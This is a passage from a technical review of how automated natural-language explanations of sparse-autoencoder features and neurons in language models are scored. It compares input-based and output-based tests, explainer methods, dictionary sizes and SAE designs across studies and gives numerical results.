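The signs refer to the effects of removing single features. A prediction of zero counted as wrong, and the probe often predicted zero or nearly zero, so its figures of 17–35% can't be compared directly with the 50% expected from coin flipping. The probe read only the last token of the prompt. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, it missed a noticeable effect for about a third of the selected features, almost always because the feature wasn't active on that token. The probe's errors in effect size are harder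 to explain this way. In small steering steps, the real effect matched the attribution almost exactly, while the probe coefficient was more than 100 times too large.

Guo and colleagues also proved that, in general, no statistic computed from activations and outputs on ordinary text can determine the effect of an intervention. Ordinary text moves the model's state only in certain directions, so two models could have the same activations and outputs on all such text but respond differently when steering pushes the state in a new direction. In their data, nearly all the typical steering change lay outside the directions the prompts covered. That was almost inevitable, because no group had more than eleven prompts and the state has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. But the proof also applies to detection, fuzzing and simulation, which use only activations on ordinary text.

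### Features that do the most damage when removed

Another approach is to find the features that matter most to the output and see how well their explanations score. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much worse the model predicted text after the feature was set to zero. They then compared the detection AUROC of the 100 most damaging features with that of 100 random ones, using random negatives. With Qwen2.5-32B as explainer and Mistral Small as scorer, the results were:

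| Model | Most damaging | Random | Most damaging, corrected SAE | Random, corrected SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.470 | 0.753 | 0.727 | 0.757 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.566 | 0.723 | 0.737 | 0.737 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.551 | 0.773 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.568 | 0.812 | 0.757 | 0.799 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.521 | 0.789 | 0.722 | 0.818 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.835 | 0.819 | 0.742 | 0.805 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.800 | 0.832 | 0.760 | 0.806 |
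| Gemma 2 9B | 0.761 | 0.833 | 0.768 | 0.801 |

In the first five models, the explanations of the features that seem to matter most are close to useless. Swapping the roles of the two language models shrank the gap in GPT-2 from 0.28 to 0.05, but the most damaging features still scored lower in all five models. In Llama 3.1 8B, they scored higher in both setups. Its SAE has a group of features that are active almost only on the start-of-text token, and these may be unusually easy to describe.

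Delisle and Tan attribute these results to how the SAE reconstructs the model's state, rather than to detection failing on the important features. In the layers they studied, a single direction accounts for 70–99.9% of the variance in the model's state, because a few activations are enormous. The SAE rebuilds this direction from dozens of features, whose contributions in other directions cancel out. Removing one feature breaks the cancellation and leaves the model in an abnormal state. In four models, removing only the part of a feature's contribution outside the dominant direction caused 88–100% of the damage caused by removing the whole contribution.

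The last two columns come from SAEs trained with the dominant direction removed. With these SAEs, the most damaging features score only slightly below random ones in most models. So most of the original gap arose because damage is a flawed measure of importance, and the gap is weak evidence about whether input-based explanations describe what features do.

A steering test supports this reading. Delisle and Tan tried to make models switch between "is" and "are" by changing up to five of the 50 most damaging features. In a sentence with a plural subject, they gave these features the values they had in a sentence with a singular subject, and vice versa. This never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. After they excluded features aligned with the dominant direction from the ranking, it worked in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases, respectively.

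### Why inputs and effects come apart

Output features and features that direct attention account for part of the gap. Another part comes from information that a feature carries but the model doesn't use. In a minimal example from Guo and colleagues, the state has two coordinates that are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. On ordinary text the first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, with a slope of 1, but changing it alone has no effect. A feature that read the first coordinate could have a flawless input-based explanation and no influence on the output.

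Effects can also be spread over many features. SAEs often split a concept among several features with similar directions, so steering one of them may produce only part of the effect. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the features with the strongest statistical link to a behavior is not the best way to steer it. Other features with directions similar to a probe's tended to work about equally well, which suggests adding them to the selection. The GPT-2 neuron tests are an extreme case, where changing the answer took hundreds of neurons. In such cases an explanation may name the right concept and still fail an intervention test on a single feature.

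### When the steering test is at fault

A failed intervention test doesn't prove that the explanation is wrong about the effect. In Delisle and Tan's test with the verbs, success depended heavily on strength. A strength of 1 copies the features' values from the other sentence, and 2 doubles the change. After excluding the features aligned with the dominant direction, the success rates were:

| Strength | GPT-2 | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma 2 2B |
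|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 9% | 32% | 4% | 65% |
| 2 | 49% | 73% | 47% | 79% |

Someone who had tried only half strength would have concluded that these features have nothing to do with verbs, partly because the test counts only a switch in the preferred word. An edit that moved the probabilities most of the way to a switch counts as having no effect.

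When Guo and colleagues steered features at five times their highest recorded activation, the effects of most features no longer resembled their attributions, because the model's response isn't linear over such a large change. Choosing a strength for each feature, as Arad and colleagues did, avoids some failures but makes features harder to compare.

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* that intervention should be a standard test of explanations, because raising the activation of a feature labeled "references to Paris" ought to produce more references to Paris. They tested SAEs, probes and lens methods on four models and found that success varied widely between features and between models. Interventions often made the text less coherent, and prompting the model worked better. They attribute the SAEs' weaker results to frequent errors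 in the feature labels, which an intervention test should catch.

The prompt also affects whether steering has a visible effect. Steering toward unicorns probably won't show if the prompt asks for the value of an integral, so Bhalla and colleagues wrote 210 open-ended prompts. They also measured the probability of words related to the feature, which can reveal an effect even when none of those words appear in the sampled text. This is an advantage over tests that grade only the text, including the intervention score.

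Finally, the intervention score is noisy because it relies on 30 pairs of texts with up to eight new tokens each. Suppose the gain in the explanation's log-probability varied from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 3. The average would then have a standard error of 3/√30, or 0.55, and a feature with a true score of 0.5 would score zero or below about a fifth of the time. Random error pulls correlations toward zero, so it could hide a modest positive link between fuzzing and intervention scores, but it wouldn't by itself make that link consistently negative. It also can't explain Guo and colleagues' results, since their steering measurements agreed closely with the gradient and disagreed with the probe.

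## Comparisons of explanation generators

An explainer can describe only the evidence it receives. Most explainers read text that activates the feature, so they should do well on input-based scores and less well on output-based ones. An explainer that reads the tokens a feature promotes should show the opposite pattern. Two comparisons mostly confirm these predictions, although the second does not hold in some dictionaries.

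### Three kinds of evidence

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared three explainers. GPT-4o mini wrote the explanations for all of them, but from different evidence:

- MaxAct, the standard method, uses the five sentences that activate the feature most strongly. Most of these explanations came from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features.
- VocabProj uses the 50 tokens that the feature's direction promotes most and the 50 that it suppresses most, according to the logit lens.
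- TokenChange steers the model on 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each. It uses the 20 tokens whose logits rise most on average and the 20 whose logits fall most.

For a decoder direction **d**, VocabProj ranks the tokens by

$$\mathbf{w} = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{d})$$

where *W*<sub>U</sub> is the matrix that turns the model's final state into logits and LayerNorm is the rescaling step just before it. The calculation skips all the layers between the feature and the output. TokenChange includes them, because the steered prompts run through the whole model. Both methods are cheap. To explain every neuron in Gemma 2 2B, MaxAct needs about 140 times as much computation as VocabProj and 390 times as much as TokenChange, even if it searches only 3.2 million tokens for activating text.

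In each model, some SAEs reconstruct the residual stream, the running state to which every layer adds its results, and others reconstruct the output of the MLP, the part of a layer that contains the neurons. Gur-Arieh and colleagues drew 40 random features per layer from each SAE, which gave 4,160 for Gemma 2 2B, 2,560 for Llama 3.1 8B and 2,880 for GPT-2. They added 2,560 neurons from the chat-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B.

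Each explanation was then evaluated with the two tests described earlier. The input test uses fitting and neutral sentences, and the output test uses three sets of steered texts. Guessing passes the output test 33.3% of the time. The table gives the percentage of explanations that passed each test, with the input test first. The GPT-2 rows cover only its smaller dictionaries.

| Features | MaxAct | VocabProj | TokenChange | All evidence in one prompt | Three explanations joined |
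|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, residual SAE | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.1 / 56.5 | 44.7 / 54.9 | 66.6 / 64.9 | 57.7 / 66.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP SAE | 50.4 / 35.1 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 31.6 / 49.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual SAE | 30.3 / 71.8 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 28.5 / 75.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP SAE | 56.4 / 49.6 | 20.2 / 48.2 | 25.4 / 53.1 | 62.7 / 51.6 | 39.1 / 55.5 |
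| GPT-2, residual SAE | 44.4 / 44.1 | 23.7 / 42.8 | 25.4 / 43.4 | 60.4 / 47.2 | 42.4 / 46.9 |
| GPT-2, MLP SAE | 39.7 / 34.0 | 6.3 / 38.3 | 6.1 / 36.5 | 50.2 / 37.1 | 24.4 / 37.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat-trained, neurons | 85.6 / 36.9 | 71.2 / 45.8 | 74.0 / 43.8 | 86.2 / 41.8 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

The 95% confidence intervals are ±1.3 to ±2.9 points. On the input test, MaxAct beats VocabProj and TokenChange in every row, by 6.5 to 33 points. On the output test, the better of VocabProj and TokenChange beats MaxAct by 3.5 to 9 points in five rows. In the residual SAEs of Llama and GPT-2, neither has a meaningful lead over MaxAct, and in Llama VocabProj trails it by almost 8 points. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that the order reverses for all models and feature types.

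Some of the output scores are close to the one third expected from guessing. If the judge recognizes the right texts for a share *k* of the features and guesses for the rest, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/3. For the Llama neurons, MaxAct's 36.9% corresponds to recognizing the right texts for 5% of neurons, and VocabProj's 45.8% to 19%. For Gemma's residual SAEs, the shares are 24% for MaxAct and 35% for VocabProj. VocabProj does better, but its explanations still fail to identify the effects of most features.

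The input scores of neurons and SAE features are not comparable. A neuron almost always has different averages on the two groups of sentences, so a meaningless explanation would pass about half the time. An SAE feature can be zero on all ten sentences, in which case the explanation fails. This is probably partly why the neurons have such high input scores.

### Combining the evidence

Explanations generated from all three kinds of evidence in one prompt had a higher input score than MaxAct's in every row, although the gain for the neurons was within the margin of error. They had a higher output score than the best single method in only three rows, the two for Gemma and the one for GPT-2's residual SAE. For Gemma's residual SAEs, the input score was 10 points higher than MaxAct's and the output score was 8 points higher than VocabProj's. For the neurons, VocabProj alone had a higher output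 score than any combination.

Surprisingly, information about outputs helps describe inputs. This may be because five sentences can have several things in common, and the list of promoted tokens helps the explainer choose among them. Another possible reason is that one sentence with the right word can be enough to pass the test, as in the earlier "don't stop" example, so an explanation that mentions more words has more chances to pass.

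The best combination also depends on the test. Joining three finished explanations gave the highest output score for both Gemma SAEs and both Llama SAEs, but in the Gemma MLP SAEs it lowered the input score from MaxAct's 50.4 to 31.6. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that longer explanations help on the input test and concise ones on the output test. That is hard to reconcile with these results, because a joined explanation should usually be the longest. A simpler account is that the model writes only five sentences for the input test and bases some of them on the two output-based explanations. The judge in the output test needs only one of the three explanations to match.

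Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the output test is noisy, but people agreed with its general result. Six graduate students rated explanations of 100 Gemma features for how well they described the feature's inputs and its effects. They preferred MaxAct for inputs, VocabProj for effects and the combined evidence for both. VocabProj's advantage was smaller than expected, perhaps because people find it hard to notice subtle changes across a dozen texts. MaxAct's advantage may be inflated, because the students compared its explanations with the same data the explainer had used.

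Gur-Arieh and colleagues also sorted pairs of explanations by hand, one from MaxAct and one from VocabProj, for 100 Gemma features. Half the features came from residual SAEs and half from MLP SAEs.

| Relation between the two explanations | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | Both describe genres of storytelling, such as horror and drama |
| Composition: each describes a different aspect, and together they give a fuller picture | 23% | Political events and milestones; days, weeks and months |
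| Abstraction: the promoted tokens express a broader concept | 23% | Bird species and wildlife; birdwatching and ornithology |
| Different: no clear connection | 13% | Notable places and organizations; self-reflection and purpose |

The sample included only explanations that passed both tests, so the shares don't describe the whole dictionary. The categories also depend on judgment. Political events and units of time count as a composition because a reader can link them, for example through election dates, but another reader might have called them different. Still, more than half of the pairs were not simply similar. For those features, one explanation could easily score well on a test where the other scores poorly.

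VocabProj and TokenChange can also explain features that never become active in the corpus, which MaxAct cannot do because it needs activating examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the two methods to write prompts for 1,850 such features in Gemma 2 2B. The prompts activated 62% of the features from residual SAEs, but only 9% of those from MLP SAEs. In 73% of the successful cases, a working prompt was just the start-of-text marker followed by one token. These explanations could help find an activating input, but most of the successes show little about when the feature would be active in ordinary text.

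### The same trade-off in *FADE*

Puri and colleagues compared four explainers on 1,000 randomly chosen features from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. Two were simple baselines that produce lists of words instead of sentences. The unembedding baseline lists the ten words that the feature promotes most, using the same projection as VocabProj. The TF-IDF baseline picks words from 15 strongly activating passages, using a formula that gives higher scores to words that are common in one set of texts but rare elsewhere. MaxAct\* is Puri and colleagues' own version of MaxAct, with a different prompt and cleaner text.

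| Explainer | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct\* | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Unembedding | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| TF-IDF | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |

MaxAct\* scores highest on the three input-based measures, and the bare list of promoted words scores highest on faithfulness, the output-based measure. The three explainers that read activating text differ by up to 0.16 on the input-based measures but have the same faithfulness score.

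Two details of the method make the exact gaps less certain. Puri and colleagues refined the prompt for MaxAct\* using *FADE*'s own measures on the same layer, which may have raised its scores. They also tested faithfulness only for explanations that scored at least 0.5 on both clarity and responsiveness, so each explainer may have been tested on a different group of features. For the unembedding baseline, that group would consist of features whose promoted words also describe the activating text. Elsewhere in the paper, MaxAct\* has an average faithfulness of 0.17 on a dictionary of the same size, with the other three scores unchanged.

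Improving an explainer that reads only activating text did little for faithfulness:

| Change to the explainer | Clarity | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B replaced by GPT-4o | 0.50 → 0.61 | 0.66 → 0.73 | 0.17 → 0.17 |
| Worked examples in the prompt, from 0 to 20 | 0.53 → 0.61 | 0.70 → 0.73 | 0.17 → 0.16 |
| Activating passages, from 5 to 50 | 0.56 → 0.60 | 0.67 → 0.71 | 0.17 → 0.17 |

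All three changes improve scores on the input-based measures, but they don't make the explanations more useful for steering. Even an explainer that is better at interpreting activating text can't identify a feature's effect if the text doesn't reveal it.

### Tuning to the simulation score

Transluce tuned its public explanations of Llama neurons to one score, simulation. It trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B on explanations that had scored well, and it kept the highest-scoring candidate for each neuron. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the resulting explanations MaxAct++.

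On the input test, MaxAct++ scored 89.8%, compared with 85.6% for MaxAct and 87.2% for the best combination. On the output test, it scored 39.0%, compared with 36.9% for MaxAct, and the confidence intervals overlap. VocabProj, TokenChange and the combinations all scored higher on that test. The benefit of the tuning therefore carried over to another input-based test, but the tuning brought little or no improvement in describing features' effects on output. The selection step may not account for all of the gain on the input test, because MaxAct++ and MaxAct also used different explainer models.

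Puri and colleagues found that the tuning did not carry over to every input-based measure. They took explanations of neurons from one layer of the same model and compared the 10% with the highest simulation scores to the full sample. The top 10% had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness, and worse purity. MaxAct\* explanations of the same neurons had slightly lower clarity but much higher responsiveness and purity.

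For example, the explanation "citations" would get low purity for a neuron that responds to both citations and Korean text. Its simulation score could still be high if the test passages happened to contain only citations. Puri and colleagues attribute the weaknesses of the Transluce explanations to training on a score that does not account for this problem.

Choosing the highest-scoring of several explanations can also inflate the score by chance. Suppose five explanations of a neuron are equally good and their measured scores differ only because of random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest score will be about 0.12 above the true value on average. Scoring the winner again on new passages would remove this inflation, but not a bias in the scoring method, such as simulation's weak penalty for broad explanations, which would affect the new passages too.

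### Strongest passages or the whole range

An explainer that reads activating text also needs a rule for choosing the passages. MaxAct uses those that activate the feature most strongly. Paulo and colleagues compared this with sampling from the feature's whole range of activations and found that the better choice varied by feature.

One of their features responds to words containing "buff". The explainer described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects, when given the strongest passages. When given the whole range, it wrote a longer explanation that covered buffers, zones and cushions but also "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy". Another feature is related to food. The strongest passages led to a clear explanation about meals, leftovers and eating, while the whole range led to a vague one about tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity.

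| Feature | Passages shown to the explainer | Fuzzing accuracy | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Buffer" | Strongest | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| "Buffer" | Whole range | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| "Food" | Strongest | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| "Food" | Whole range | 0.57 | 0.54 |

If the scorer correctly rejected all 100 negatives, its detection accuracy of 0.74 with the narrow explanation means that it accepted 48 of the 100 activating passages. With the broader explanation, it would have accepted 86. About half of the feature's activity would then lie outside the ordinary meaning of "buffer". A test that used only the most strongly activating passages would probably have missed this, and the narrow explanation might have scored higher because it is easier to apply.

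With the food feature, the explainer failed to find a pattern in the more varied passages. Its explanation scored little better than guessing, even though the test covered the same range of activations as those passages. The food explanation written from the strongest passages also scored well on that range, so the weaker passages must have been related to food closely enough for a scorer using that explanation to recognize them.

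Across more than 500 features, explanations written from passages spanning the whole range of activation strengths had better average fuzzing and detection scores than those written from only the strongest passages. It made little difference whether Paulo and colleagues drew the passages at random or took equal numbers from each part of the range. Explanations from the strongest passages produced fewer false positives on non-activating text but missed more of the weakly activating passages.

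Different scores weigh these two kinds of mistakes differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a narrow explanation covers 60% of a feature's activating passages and wrongly covers 1% of all others, while a broad one covers 80% and wrongly covers 5%. The broad explanation has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.875 to 0.795. But if the feature is active on one passage in a thousand, the narrow one has the higher F1 on the whole corpus, 0.10 to 0.03. Paulo and colleagues used equal numbers of activating and random non-activating passages, which helps explanations from the whole activation range. Their result is good evidence about coverage but doesn't settle which method would have better precision on a large corpus.

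### Agents that investigate a feature

Another approach, which takes more compute, is to let a language model investigate the feature before it writes an explanation. Parkhamchuk and Payne built such an agent during the fall 2025 round of SPAR, a research program. The agent could look up passages that activate the feature at any strength, write sentences to test a hypothesis, inspect the tokens the feature promotes and steer the model.

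They first read explanations of 50 Gemma 2 2B features from Delphi, EleutherAI's software for the pipeline described earlier, and judged 19 inadequate. Of these, seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the inputs of what appeared to be output features, three were unclear or too long, and two were wrong. The agent's tools were meant to fix these problems.

For 27 features, they compared the agent with Delphi and with human interpretability researchers who could also test prompts and steer the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the automated explanations and did the scoring:

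| Explanations from | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Human researchers | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |

The agent and Delphi each had the best score on 13 features, so the small gap between their averages is weak evidence that either is better. The agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of their standard explanations at $200 per million features, or $0.0002 each.

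The researchers' explanations scored 27 points below Delphi's on detection but less than 2 points below on embedding. One example casts doubt on the detection scores. Delphi described a feature as "The phrase 'so far'" and scored 97.5%, while the researchers' explanation listed "so far", "thus far" and "to date" and scored 59%. Every passage that fits Delphi's explanation also fits the researchers'. If the scorer applied both literally, the researchers' explanation could score much lower only if many of the negatives contained "thus far" or "to date", which is unlikely for random text. The scorer probably misapplied the longer explanation.

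Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the human explanations better by criteria they set themselves, such as covering edge cases and stating effects on the output. That doesn't make the explanations better overall, since one that confuses a language model may also confuse a person. Paulo and colleagues, by contrast, found that explanations by a person, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about the same. The results may differ because Parkhamchuk and Payne's researchers tried to describe much more than the activating text.

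The human explanation of another feature, that it anticipates words related to applications, scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the inputs scored 85.5%. None of the three scores measures effects on the output, so a correct statement about those effects doesn't raise the score and can distract the scorer. Parkhamchuk and Payne also attribute the agent's rare use of its steering tool to this lack of reward.

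The agent could also call the scorer while it worked. In one run, it tried 45 times to rephrase an explanation, without investigating the feature any further, and gained about 2 points. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised its instructions, its explanations became more like Delphi's. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring explanation beat both the agent and Delphi. Transluce used the same kind of selection. The comparison included no output-based test, so it could not show whether selection improved anything besides the score.

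Parkhamchuk and Payne see the similar results as weak evidence that the SAE's features, rather than the explainers, limit the scores. They also found a correlation of 0.81 between the agent's and Delphi's scores, which they think suggests that the two methods converge on similar explanations. It could equally mean that some features are easy for any method to explain. The evidence that the features limit the scores is weak because it comes from only 27 features and a scorer that seems to mishandle detailed explanations.

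### Explainers trained on a feature's direction

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach and removed the activating text. Their explainer, a Gemma 3 model, receives a fixed prompt. At one layer, they add the feature's decoder direction to the model's state, scaled in proportion to that state. They train the later layers so that the model responds with the feature's explanation from Neuronpedia. The trained model can explain new features without a search for activating passages.

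A judge counted how often each model's explanations agreed with Neuronpedia's. When the largest model (27 billion parameters) was trained on 48,000 examples from layer 16, its explanations agreed for 52% of new features. They agreed for 56% of a set of 1,000 features with stricter quality requirements. At a late layer, explanations from a model with 1 billion parameters agreed for less than 7% of either set.

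These percentages measure how well the explainer imitates MaxAct. Neuronpedia's explanations come from strongly activating text, and Meng and colleagues kept only features whose examples had a coherent pattern that matched the explanation. They acknowledge that agreement does not show that an explanation is correct, and they did not report detection, fuzzing, simulation or intervention scores. If the trained model correctly described a feature's effect where Neuronpedia described its inputs, the judge would probably count the description as an error.

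Agreement also declined in later layers. With 12,000 training examples, the largest model's agreement fell from 48% at layer 16 to about 40% at layers 31 and 40, then to 25% at layer 53. In other models, late-layer features tend to promote different words from those they respond to, so their directions may contain less information about the activating text. The decline may also occur because a direction added at a late layer leaves the explainer fewer layers to turn it into a sentence. Scoring the same explanations on activating text and on steered text would help separate the two possibilities.

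## Comparisons of dictionaries and of neurons with learned features

Researchers also compare whole dictionaries by their average explanation scores, and here too the result can depend on which score they use. Paulo and colleagues found that a larger dictionary had better-explained features than a smaller one, while Puri and colleagues found the opposite. Both tested SAEs from Gemma Scope, a collection that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models.

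### Larger and smaller dictionaries

Paulo and colleagues compared dictionaries of 16,000 and 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B. The median fuzzing score was 0.73 for the smaller one and 0.76 for the larger, and the median detection score was 0.70 and 0.74. Puri and colleagues compared 16,000 with 65,000 features for Gemma 2 2B, using two sets of explanations:

| Explanations | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
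|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct\* | 0.57 → 0.46 | 0.78 → 0.71 | 0.69 → 0.66 | 0.17 → 0.15 |
| Neuronpedia | 0.43 → 0.29 | 0.67 → 0.64 | 0.60 → 0.56 | 0.17 → 0.13 |

The gain in detection is small enough that missing features could account for it. Suppose the rarely active features mentioned earlier, 30% of the larger dictionary and 10% of the smaller, had no score but would all have scored at the bottom. In this worst case, including them would lower the medians to roughly 0.65 for the larger dictionary and 0.68 for the smaller, reversing their order.

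Other evidence suggests that the gain is real and that the choice of model doesn't explain the conflict. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) ran a version of detection on Gemma Scope dictionaries of 16,000 to 1 million features as part of *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for SAEs. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the score rose with dictionary size for both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The judge is an unlikely cause of the conflict, since Puri and colleagues also used GPT-4o mini for their evaluation. The explainer is an unlikely cause too, since both sets of explanations in the table got worse, which leaves the tests themselves as the remaining candidate.

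*SAEBench* gives the judge 14 passages per feature, of which four activate the feature and ten are random, and the score is the share it classifies correctly. A judge that rejected every passage would score 10/14, or 0.71. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measured an average of 0.84 for a Gemma Scope dictionary of 65,000 features. Even at that score, much of the features' activity is unexplained. The judge recognized only 44% of the activating passages if it rejected all the random ones, and 56% if it wrongly accepted 5% of the random ones.

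Random passages also rarely reveal that an explanation is too broad, especially for a rare feature, as the earlier calculations showed. Clarity does reveal this, because it is computed from the feature's activations on sentences written from the explanation. If the feature is zero on all the random text and ties count as half, clarity equals the share of the written sentences that activate the feature.

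Suppose a small dictionary has one feature for the word "stop", and a larger dictionary splits it into four, for "don't stop", "bus stop", "full stop" and all other uses. If the explainer writes "the word *stop*" for all five features, detection with random negatives can give each a perfect score. But a set of sentences about stopping would be divided among the four narrow features, so their average clarity would be 0.25, compared with 1 for the original feature.

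Puri and colleagues similarly suggest that clarity fell because larger dictionaries divide concepts more finely and the explainer has trouble putting the exact concept into words. The drop was much smaller than in the example, so most features presumably either don't split this badly or get more specific explanations when they do.

Responsiveness, which uses only natural text, also fell, so generated sentences can't fully explain the drop in clarity. But both scores go down when a text fits the explanation and doesn't activate the feature.

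### Features that miss their own kind of text

A larger dictionary could also lose clarity because its features are less reliable. Tian and colleagues tested this with their sensitivity measure, which uses newly written texts instead of explanations. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for Gemma Scope dictionaries with 65,000 features, and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with 1 million. Sensitivity also fell as dictionary size increased in seven other sets of SAEs, each with a different design.

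One known cause is feature absorption. Suppose an SAE has one feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "snake". Both would be active on "snake", which is redundant, and training rewards the SAE for using fewer active features. The general feature may therefore stay at zero on "snake" and a few other words that have their own features. "Words that begin with S" is still the best short explanation, but it now has exceptions that are hard to guess. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow.

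Detection scores barely reflect such exceptions, because an exception affects the score only if it turns up among the random negatives. In a dictionary of 1 million features, Tian and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between sensitivity and the *SAEBench* detection score. Of 1,347 features with detection scores of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less. Other features had high sensitivity but low detection scores. Most of these looked interpretable on inspection, so Tian and colleagues attribute the mismatch to noise in the detection score.

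Falling sensitivity probably accounts for only part of the drop in clarity. Sensitivity fell by about 0.07 while the dictionaries grew sixteenfold, whereas clarity fell by 0.11 or more over a fourfold increase. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different layers and Tian and colleagues had excluded many features. Tian and colleagues also found a more direct sign that the explanations are partly at fault. In early trials, when they also gave the text-writing model an automated explanation, its texts became less likely to activate the feature. They think the explanations were sometimes too general.

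The two results on dictionary size are compatible. A larger dictionary's explanations may be slightly better for distinguishing passages that activate a feature from unrelated text, but worse for predicting whether the feature will be active on a new sentence that fits the description.

### Neurons and SAE features

SAEs are supposed to give researchers units that are easier to explain than neurons, and on detection they do. Neurons are active on far more tokens than SAE features, so Paulo and colleagues counted a neuron as active only where it was among the 32 most active on a token. Median detection scores were still much lower for neurons:

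| Model | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.59 | 0.70 (16,000 features), 0.74 (131,000) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 0.83 (262,000) |

Explanations assigned at random scored 0.51, so the explanations of Llama's neurons were barely better than random ones by this measure. With a looser cutoff of 256 neurons per token, the scores were 0.57 for Gemma and 0.53 for Llama. Karvonen and colleagues also found that SAE features scored clearly higher than neurons on detection.

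Puri and colleagues got a split result for Gemma 2 2B. These are the averages for 1,000 neurons and 1,000 SAE features from layer 20, with the version of their prompt that lists each word's activation as a number:

| | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| SAE features | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.17 |

Neurons score higher than SAE features on clarity but lower on every other measure. Puri and colleagues found a group of SAE features with low clarity but moderate to high responsiveness and purity. The descriptions of these features are close but imprecise, such as "belt" for a feature that represents "under someone's belt".

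The clarity scale may also favor neurons, for much the same reason as Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input test. An SAE feature can stay at zero on every sentence, while a neuron rarely does. If a neuron's values were unrelated to its explanation, its clarity would still average about 0.15 by chance with ten written sentences and a large random sample. Using more sentences would lower this average, but it wouldn't remove differences caused by style, as when a neuron responds to a language model's tidy prose. A lead of 0.08 is therefore weak evidence that neurons have more precise explanations.

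The gap in faithfulness is harder to dismiss, but its size depends on the intervention. Puri and colleagues steered with neurons by multiplying their current values by various factors, but for SAE features they used multiples of the highest activation in their data. A neuron near zero therefore hardly changes, while an SAE feature changes a lot even where it would normally be inactive. The comparison would be fairer if both interventions were adjusted to produce the same KL divergence, as Paulo and colleagues did for SAE features. Neurons might still do badly, since it took hundreds of them to change an answer in the GPT-2 experiments. In the four layers of Gemma 2 2B that Puri and colleagues tested, average faithfulness for neurons was never above 0.025.

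The result could differ in other layers. Neurons in layer 12 had a clarity of only 0.44, and many of the 50 that Puri and colleagues inspected by hand responded to several unrelated things. Layer 20 may also have benefited from the prompt tuning mentioned earlier.

### Rankings of SAE designs

Karvonen and colleagues also trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, which differ mainly in how they keep most features at zero. The standard design, described at the start, is called ReLU. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest features at each token and sets the rest to zero. Matryoshka SAEs contain nested dictionaries, so a small group of features has to reconstruct the model's state without the others. This encourages the SAE to keep general features alongside specific ones.

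With 65,000 features and typical levels of sparsity, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures:

- Absorption, as described above.
- Sparse probing, which tests whether a single feature can identify a known concept, such as a person's profession.
- RAVEL, which tests whether changing features can alter one fact without disturbing others. The model might come to place Paris in Japan while still answering that people there speak French.
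- Spurious correlation removal (SCR). A classifier learns professions from biographies in which, for instance, every professor is a man and every nurse a woman. The test removes the features most associated with gender and measures how much better the classifier then identifies professions in a balanced sample.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which tests whether removing the features for one class, such as dentists, harms only the classifier for that class.

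Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* page describes the result for sparse probing as near best, and adds that the advantages may shrink or disappear in smaller dictionaries.

Detection is not among the five. Karvonen and colleagues note that automated explanation scores have often failed to distinguish between SAE designs. In earlier work by Anthropic, most designs scored about the same, although they all beat the standard ReLU design. Detection scores would therefore have given someone choosing an SAE little reason to prefer Matryoshka.

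The measures also disagree about dictionary size and sparsity. For most designs, larger dictionaries did better on detection but worse on absorption and SCR. Features were often easier to interpret when fewer were active per token, but results on RAVEL, TPP and absorption improved when more were active.

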